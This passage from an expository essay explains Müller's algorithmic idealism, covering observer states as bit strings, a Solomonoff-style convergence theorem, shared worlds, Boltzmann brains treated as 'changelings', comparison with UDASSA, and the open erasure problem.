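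In a preprint, Müller (2018) describes an observer's state as a string of bits that covers everything she currently experiences and remembers, like a complete scan of her brain. In the simplest version of the theory, a state x is always followed by x0 or x1, and the probability of each is M's rescaled probability for that next bit.

Solomonoff's convergence theorem says that if a computable process μ produces the data, the predictions of M approach those of μ. Müller's main theorem assumes instead that M produces the data:

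**For every computable process μ, there is a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)) that the chances given by M approach those given by μ.**

The reason is roughly that M is a mixture. Drawing data from a mixture means choosing one of its hypotheses at random, by weight, and letting it generate the data. The chosen hypothesis is μ with probability about 2^(−K(μ)), and Solomonoff's theorem then applies. If a process has a 10-bit description, M's predictions therefore converge to that process's predictions with probability at least one in 1,024. For a 20-bit description, the probability is at least about one in a million.

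An observer to whom this happens will find that her experiences follow short probabilistic laws. A program for μ also computes many things besides her own state, and she can treat these as an external world that causes what she sees. If she remembers a brick falling towards her foot, the computation explains the pain that follows. Location bits count here too, because K(μ) covers her place in that world as well as its laws.

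The theorem does not imply that an observer's state will be simple. For example, a fair coin has a short description, but a record of 1,000 tosses usually does not. The theorem also gives a separate lower bound for each process, and these bounds need not add up to 1. By itself, it does not rule out observers whose experiences never come to follow any computable law.

### Shared worlds and Boltzmann brains

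So far, every observer could be alone in a private world. Müller uses two guinea pigs, Abby and Bambi, to explain how observers come to share one. The laws of Abby's world give a probability for what she will see Bambi's brain do next. The postulate gives a probability for what Bambi will experience next, based only on Bambi's own state. These two probabilities may differ at first. But Abby's world is computable, so Bambi's brain follows a computable process in it, and M's predictions approach the probabilities of any such process as Bambi accumulates data. For example, if Abby will almost certainly see Bambi watch the sun rise, then by then Bambi will almost certainly see it rise too.

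The two can differ when an observer's state does not reflect what is about to happen to her. In *Algorithmic Idealism*, Müller (2026) imagines someone who runs a simulated world and places a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside the house of an inhabitant called Charlie. The Charlie on the screen will soon be astonished, but her state when the rabbit is placed contains nothing about it, so M still predicts an ordinary day. On this theory, Charlie herself will probably continue to experience a world without the rabbit, and the surprised figure on the screen no longer represents what happens to her. Müller used to call such a figure a probabilistic zombie and now prefers "changeling".

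Müller treats Boltzmann brains in the same way. Suppose your present state exists in one brain on Earth and in 10^100 brains in a thermal bath. Azhar and colleagues would have you reason as if you were equally likely to be any of them. Müller holds that you are the state itself, which all the brains realise, rather than one particular brain that you can't identify. What you experience next depends on M, and a state full of memories of regular surroundings makes further regularity by far the most likely continuation. The brains in the bath therefore become changelings, and you should expect ordinary life to go on however many of them there are.

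UDASSA leads to a similar expectation for a different reason. It counts every copy but gives almost no weight to those with long addresses. Müller's version needs no estimate of address lengths in a particular cosmology. But its only postulate is that induction works, so an observer who doubts that her memories are a guide to the future won't find a reason to trust them in it. Müller answers that the theory recovers the ordinary predictions of physics, which gives some reason to rely on it where physics makes no predictions.

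### Algorithmic idealism and its costs

*Algorithmic Idealism* turns the theory into a framework with two postulates. Under the first, an observer's "self state" determines everything that is true of her at that moment. Under the second, her next state is random, with probabilities given by a universal method of induction. Different choices of states and method give different models, and the version with growing strings of bits is one of them.

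In that version, states can only get longer, so each contains a complete record of all earlier ones and an observer never forgets anything. Müller calls the task of allowing for forgetting the erasure problem, and he has not yet solved it. He needs a model in which states can lose information and the theorem about an apparent external world still holds. Until he has one, the theory has no firm answer to some of the questions that motivated it, such as what to expect at death.

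The search program is not a problem for this theory. A program that runs every universe and prints one observer's data assigns those data the same probabilities as the direct program does, so both describe the same process μ. The theory does not distinguish an observer in the only universe from an observer in one of infinitely many. Müller goes further and denies that physical existence is a property that a state can have or lack.

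In return, physicists would have to accept that a common world is only an approximation, which holds for observers with enough data and fails for some others. The predictions also become less definite. Finney had hoped that one universal machine would some day stand out as the natural choice, whereas Müller counts as predictions only statements that hold for every universal machine. This removes the arbitrary choice of machine. But different machines favour different continuations of a stream of ten zeros, so the theory does not determine which bit is more likely to come next.
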